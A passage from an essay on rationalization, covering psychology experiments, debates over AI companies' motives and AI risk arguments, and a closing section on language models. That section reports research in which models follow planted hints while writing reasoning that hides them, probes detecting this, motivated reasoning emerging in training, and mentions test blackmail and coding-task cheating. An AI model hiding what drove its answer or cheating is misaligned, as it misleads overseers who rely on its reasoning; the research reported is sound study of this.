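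This is a fair reason not to dismiss the theory over its small effects. But it also means that these experiments provide no evidence that rationalization is useful, since any change of attitude they produced was a mistake. If the reply is right, people should learn more from actions that carry information than from actions that do not. Cushman similarly predicts that someone who jumps away from a rubber snake should dismiss the jump as a false alarm, not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

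Choice blindness is a harder case for the theory. Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall report that when people accept and explain a choice they did not make, their later attitudes can shift markedly towards it. Others explain the false choice fluently and then go back to their original one. A few accept the false choice but admit that they have no idea why they chose it, so they at least avoid inventing a reason for it. It is unclear which of these people the theory should count as rational.

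### Nineteen dollars too much

Many commentators objected that Cushman had left out the most familiar kind of rationalization. The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe a woman called Dana whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices the mistake. She thinks that anyone who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he recently sold her a wet paper anyway, so she keeps the money. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

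Dana finds her reasons before she acts, and might have returned the money if she had not found any. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) defines this pejorative sense of the word more exactly. A person favours a conclusion because of some factor that is not good evidence for it, such as self-interest. The same factor then biases the person's search for reasons, and they end up endorsing a justification that does not mention that factor.

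They offer two tests. The first is whether the person would have stayed about as confident without those reasons, either by finding others or by giving up on justification. The second is whether the person would have thought the reasons good enough without the preference. Dana seems to fail both. The tests are only signs, because even a determined rationalizer sometimes finds an excellent argument. Favouring a conclusion in advance can also be reasonable. For example, if a study by ice cream manufacturers finds that ice cream prolongs life, a reader has good grounds to be suspicious and look for flaws.

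Dana probably could not learn anything from her action. She already knew she wanted the money, and her new belief that the seller deserves to lose it is no better supported than before. Ellis and Schwitzgebel add that such reasoning spoils discussion. If a friend refutes Dana's point about the wet newspaper, she will look for another, because it was never the basis of her view.

Cushman accepts that people rationalize before they act, and extends his theory to cover this. A diner may have reasons for ordering tea but a habit of ordering cake. She could revise the habit to suit her reasons, or revise her reasons to suit the habit, perhaps by deciding that it is Lisa's birthday and Lisa would be disappointed if nobody had cake. Cushman says that information should pass from whichever system is more likely to be right. He leaves open how the mind decides which system that is, and this matters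 because someone like Dana will tend to trust whichever favours her.

Cushman also distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which makes a person look good to themselves or others, from self-benefiting rationalization, which improves their later reasoning. The two differ in function but may share a mechanism, as a roof keeps off both rain and sun. He half-seriously suggests that he should have called his article "Self-Reflection Is Useful". The distinction answers the charge that he was defending Dana. It also narrows his claim and makes it harder to apply, because the diner's thought about Lisa could be of either kind and might feel the same to the diner either way.

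### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Cushman had already helped run an experiment on how people get from particular judgments to general principles. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel's blog post about it, describes a well-known pair of cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the person. The doctrine of double effect would justify the difference. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

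In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

A natural interpretation is that the order influenced the philosophers' verdicts, and that they then endorsed principles to fit. Philosophers often adjust principles to match their judgments about cases, and Cushman counts this as representational exchange. This is sensible if the judgments reflect something relevant, but the order of the questions has no bearing on whether the doctrine of double effect is true, so on this interpretation they based a principle partly on something irrelevant. Another possibility is that the order changed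 which considerations were fresh in their minds, and so affected the principles directly.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording on their judgments. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment.

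### Persuading others and being predictable

Rationalization could benefit people even if it did not improve their reasoning. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that people reason mainly to persuade others, and Sacha Altay and Mercier apply this to Cushman's question. If people rationalize to protect their reputations, they should do it more in front of others, and should sometimes accept false beliefs because those beliefs are easy to defend. Altay and Mercier cite studies in which people were less likely to feel dissonance, or to rationalize, when their actions were private. In another study, having to justify their decisions made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of.

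Altay and Mercier also explain why people stick to reasons they invented for show. Giving a reason commits the speaker to acting on it in future, and people who break such commitments lose their good reputation.

They argue that rationalization is peculiar to humans, because only humans have to manage their reputations in this way. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, cite experiments in which capuchin monkeys came to like a treat less after rejecting it. The monkeys were not preparing to defend their choices, so at least some changes of preference after a choice must have another explanation. But the monkeys were not giving reasons either, so persuasion may still explain why people give them.

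The philosopher Neil Levy, like Stanford and colleagues, emphasises predictability instead. People who act on a consistent set of beliefs and desires are easier to work with because their partners can anticipate what they will do. Levy adds that people who state their reasons also show others which parts of an action are worth copying. Cushman accepts this as a further benefit of representational exchange. A person with a peanut allergy may be harmed if a friend just says "Eat these cookies", but not if the friend says that they eat the cookies because they love the peanuts in them.

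Stanford and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, in which people judged how much danger a child was in when a parent left the child alone. People thought the danger was greater if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, even though the circumstances were otherwise identical. Their moral disapproval apparently changed their view of the facts. This is evidence against the idea that people adjust their beliefs only to make them more accurate. It is weaker evidence for the claim about predictability, because it does not show that people with more coherent beliefs were easier to predict.

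The two social accounts imply different behavior. People who rationalize to persuade others would give different reasons to different audiences, while people who rationalize to be predictable would give everyone the same reasons. The comparison of Hong Kong and the United States does not distinguish between the accounts, because people who follow the norms of their own culture are both easier to approve of and easier to predict.

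### Planning without rationalizing

Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle propose the most direct tests of Cushman's theory. If rationalizing helps people plan, training them to do it should improve their later plans, preventing them from doing it should make those plans worse, and people who do it often should plan better than people who seldom do. Saxe and Nettle note that cognitive behavioural therapy, which may encourage something similar, reduces self-harm and improves problem solving. However, therapists also teach patients to challenge their explanations, so the benefit could come from that. Saxe and Nettle also warn that brooding over one's past actions is associated with depression and anxiety, but not particularly with good planning.

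Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann suggest following people over time to see whether those who rationalize more have greater well-being, have better reputations or do better at work. The evidence they review is discouraging. In one study, people who rationalized their hiring decisions discriminated more by gender but thought they were more objective. Cushman replies that psychologists who look for harmful uses of rationalization will find them, and asks whether people who rationalize acts of charity become more generous.

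Tierney and Uhlmann also describe an experiment on whether invented reasons last long enough to affect later decisions, as Cushman's theory requires. The race of the victims in a moral dilemma influenced which general principle participants endorsed, and participants then applied the same principle to a second dilemma with victims of another race. Their reasons did affect the later decision, but they had adopted the principle because of a prejudice.

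As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have prevented people from rationalizing and then measured how well they plan. Such an experiment is difficult because it must stop people from explaining their actions without also stopping them from thinking about the task. The actions must also be worth learning from, unlike the random choices in most dissonance experiments. Researchers could, for example, use rewards to teach people a useful habit without telling them why it works, ask only half of them to explain it, and then change the task so that the habit alone no longer succeeds.

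## What does an accusation of rationalization prove in debates about AI?

Experimenters can sometimes design a study to show what caused a choice, but nobody can do that in a public argument, so people who accuse an opponent of rationalizing are usually guessing from the opponent's interests. Even if the guess is right, it proves little about whether the opponent's conclusion is true. If an employee of an AI company says that its work is safe enough to continue, the employee's salary is a reason to give the bare assertion less weight, but not to ignore the employee's arguments, which other people can check.

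A motive also affects some statements more than others. Suppose an outsider and an employee must each call a company's work either safe or dangerous.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the work is safe | Chance if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider says "safe" | 80% | 20% | 4 in favour of safe |
| Employee says "safe" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 in favour of safe |
| Outsider says "dangerous" | 20% | 80% | 4 in favour of dangerous |
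| Employee says "dangerous" | 10% | 40% | 4 in favour of dangerous |

The salary makes the employee's reassurance much weaker evidence than the outsider's, but the employee's warning is just as strong.

Yudkowsky ends *The Bottom Line* by warning against a misuse of his story of the two boxes, which he meant as a caution for one's own thinking. Someone determined to keep their present beliefs can say "My opponent is a clever arguer," which is itself a clever argument and works equally well against every unwelcome conclusion. But a clever arguer can still be right, and Yudkowsky gives the example that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

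A commenter on the post asked what would show that an author had written the conclusion first. Someone suggested looking at the author's record of accuracy, their incentives, and a sample of the evidence to see whether they had left things out. The same person added that many conclusions are only tentative. Someone might start with an estimate of 65 when an unbiased one would be 45, and end up at 55 after working through the arguments. An accusation of rationalization can be partly right about this person, even though they learned something from the arguments.

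An accusation of rationalization is more informative when the accused person behaves in certain ways. Rationalizers tend to apply a standard to one side only, which Galef's self-tests are designed to detect. They also replace each argument that fails and stay as confident as before, though losing an argument should make them less confident unless they have learned something new. And they abandon commitments once keeping them becomes burdensome. Honest people sometimes do all of these things for good reasons, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much more often rationalizers do them. Even proof that someone rationalized would not settle whether their conclusion was true.

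### "Someone else will build it"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online material, they ask why people who call this technology dangerous go on building it. They say that when worried parents ask engineers this question, the engineers think quickly and answer that otherwise China will do it first. They add, "But that isn't what they said when OpenAI began." Yudkowsky and Soares think the answer appeals because it could justify the work, whether or not it was anyone's reason for entering the field, though they say this is a guess.

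Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show the same people giving different reasons at different times to prove that developers had swapped one reason for another. An engineer who joined OpenAI in 2023 cannot have dropped a reason that its founders gave in 2015, and Chinese competition may have become a better reason since then. Their argument about what people do now is stronger. They say that if someone really thought both an American and a Chinese superintelligence would be horrible, that person would at least raise the idea of a treaty. They also quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that AI was happening whether he worked on it or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

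Joe Carlsmith (2025) answered the charge of rationalization in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, written as he was about to take a job that would expose him to it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving a grant-making organisation to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and said that its medical and economic benefits do not justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else will do it otherwise. He warned that this argument also has bad versions, such as one that adds "I want to be part of the action", which is close to what Musk said.

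Readers can assess Carlsmith's own version without knowing his motives. He argues that a company at the frontier can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as demonstrating dangerous behaviour in leading models, setting good industry practice and lending credibility to regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that one also has to imagine what the company's staff would be doing instead. Some people object that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. Carlsmith replies that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not lead them to hold back. He supports global restraint on superintelligence, and so passes the test that Yudkowsky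 and Soares set, although he says it is not the focus of his work.

In the comments, one reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in a company whose product he might have to judge unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and helping his family. Another Anthropic employee wrote that they had never noticed their shares affecting what they argued for inside the company. A reader replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that there isn't one, and the experiments on shocks and stockings support that reply.

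Carlsmith's better safeguard is that he published his views on AI before he joined, so anyone can compare them with what he writes later. If his shares bias him towards reassurance, his warning also deserves the weight described in the last row of the table. Another commenter observed that many people assume the opposite, that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Anthropic's conduct soon gave critics stronger evidence than its motives. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, saying it had learned a lot in over two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version drops the pledge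 to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A promise to pause unilaterally matters only when competitors are not pausing, so Anthropic gave up its promise in the circumstances where it mattered. That is a good reason to discount similar promises in future, but weaker evidence that any particular person rationalized. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for abandoning its commitments, but notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made them and considers the whole strategy of specific commitments a mistake. The change also does not show that a unilateral pause would have made the world safer.

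The change weakens Carlsmith's case less than that of someone who joined because of the pledge. Months earlier, he had said he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing at significant cost to its business, and that a time might come when it should drop out of the race alone. A commenter asked what conditions would lead to that, and quoted an interview in which Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, answered a similar question. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. The argument that "someone else will" can therefore justify continuing through a great deal of ambiguous evidence. It would be easier to trust from people who had said in advance what evidence would make them stop.

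### The same conclusion since 2008

Yudkowsky and Soares face the opposite charge. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier says that their beliefs about AI have outlasted the reasons for them. She writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and argued that its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. Companies now build AI systems by training neural networks on data. The book argues that this is dangerous because nobody can insert the right values into such a system by hand. Collier writes that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the new technology at length and "come to the exact same conclusions they always have". She adds that all the objections they answer in one central chapter already existed in 2008.

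This complaint is logically sound and follows from Yudkowsky's own account of inquiry. If he would have been equally confident of disaster from hand-written AI, learning that companies grow AI instead should not have made him more confident.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They have an interest in the answer too. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and begin by saying that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. Their example is the book's treatment of current AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendly talk reveals little about its aims, because developers trained it to talk that way. Yet they count blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and an antisemitic outburst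 as what one would expect from AI with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. They say that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

Some of this apparent double standard is reasonable. A model trained to sound friendly will do so whether or not it would remain friendly with more power, so its friendliness is almost no evidence either way. Cheating that developers did not want is more informative, because it shows that their training did not fully work. But it does not show that the model's drives are alien, since a model with human-like drives might cheat too.

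*Contra Collier on IABIED* is a reply by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. The researcher does not remember a sudden change of values ever being the main argument. The argument, as the researcher recalls it, was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them, which would apply to hand-written and trained AI alike. If the researcher is right, Yudkowsky kept one argument that the change in technology did not refute, rather than finding new arguments for an old conclusion. The researcher says the book describes current systems partly because readers know them and partly to show how little their makers understand them.

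Yudkowsky's history does not fit the charge neatly either. Collier herself says that he started his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence and turned against the idea soon afterwards. He has since admitted that he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks, which corrected an important premise but did not change his conclusion.

The exchange became more productive when Collier and the MIRI researcher discussed the arguments. Collier had written that the book's case depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself until it exceeds all of humanity. The researcher pointed out that in the book's story of an AI takeover, this happens only after the AI has already won. Collier replied in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate, but she still thought the story needed a sudden jump in ability. She also objected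 to the book's claim that death is certain, though she would have accepted a claim that the chance of it is unacceptably high. The researcher agreed that the book does not show that disaster is certain.

They still disagreed about whether experience with weaker AI will teach people enough to control stronger AI. Barnett and colleagues think it will. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and expect engineers to fix problems while AI is at that stage. The MIRI researcher compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers can learn a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they have only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid if failure would kill everyone. Knowing when Yudkowsky made up his mind would not show who is right, and neither would good behaviour by weaker AI if both sides expect AI to be manageable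 until it is strong enough to take over.

### Models that know the answer first

People make a version of the same charge against language models, and in this case researchers can test it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats this "chain of thought" as a series of sentences, separated from the final answer by markers. A chain of thought can improve a model's answer, and it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer, but it is a true record only if the answer depended on it.

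*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model's answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning, and calls that answer "pre-committed". Earlier researchers looked for such cases by removing the reasoning and checking whether the model still answered correctly, or by planting a mistake in the reasoning and checking whether the model followed it to a wrong answer. Psychologists cannot do this with people, because people remember the question and researchers cannot replace one line of their thinking, so Haidt's interviewers could only argue with the reasons students gave.

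If a model gives the correct answer without the reasoning, it did not need the reasoning to reach that answer. It may still have used the reasoning when it was there, and the result does not imply any bias. Someone who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 can still show the working when a teacher asks. An accusation of rationalization normally means something worse, that an irrelevant influence determined the answer and the stated reasons conceal it.

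Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied a case closer to this. They gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint, much as Schwitzgebel and Ellis's rationalizer leaves out the factor that biased the search. Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Before the model began its reasoning, the probes predicted this motivated reasoning as well as another language model could detect it by reading the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the other model.

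This is more direct evidence about timing than anything psychologists have for moral judgment. It still leaves some doubt about the cause, because a probe might partly be detecting that a question is hard, and a model may rely on hints more for those questions. Following the hint could also be sensible, since hints are often right. The clearer fault is that the model doesn't mention the hint in its written reasons.

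Researchers can deliberately train a model to reason backward from a given answer, so that they know the conclusion came before the reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts that included the correct answer and asked for "plausible reasoning" to support it. One question asked for the fewest swaps that would make the digits of 10001111001110 alternate, and the prompt gave the answer as −1, meaning that no number of swaps would work. That answer is correct because the string has eight ones and six zeros, and an alternating string of that length needs seven of each.

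The researchers trained this model on the same written reasoning as an ordinary model that had not seen the answers. The same sentences therefore served as a derivation for one model and as a justification for the other. Someone who wants to know whether the digits can alternate can check the count and ignore the difference. Someone who wants to know whether the model could solve the next problem unaided cannot. (Knowing the answer also does not prove that a model makes no use of the steps it writes, so even here the reasoning may have done some work.)

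Training can produce motivated reasoning without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for some outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) tested models on goals that conflicted with what their training had rewarded. As training went on, their reasoning could shift from genuine to motivated, even though nobody had rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself. In one example, the reasoning increasingly justified doing what the user asked. Another model graded how motivated the reasoning was across five tasks, so the results depend partly on that model's judgment.

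This resembles rationalization as Cushman describes it, except that the woman in his snake example forms a lasting belief. Writing an explanation does not by itself change what a model has learned, so the model will not retain the explanation in its next conversation. Developers can make such explanations have a lasting effect by training models on them. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and its answer, then writes reasoning that might connect them. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) aims to reduce explanations that merely justify the given answer, partly because developers use written reasoning to train other models.

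The comparison with people is weakest on motives and sincerity. Dana wanted to keep her $19, but a hint can change a model's answer without the model wanting anything. These experiments also don't show that a model that leaves out the hint is confabulating, because it may have no view of its own reasons that could be mistaken. Unlike Yudkowsky's clever arguer, a model produces its final answer after its reasoning and can draw on that reasoning, so a justification that goes badly can still change the answer.
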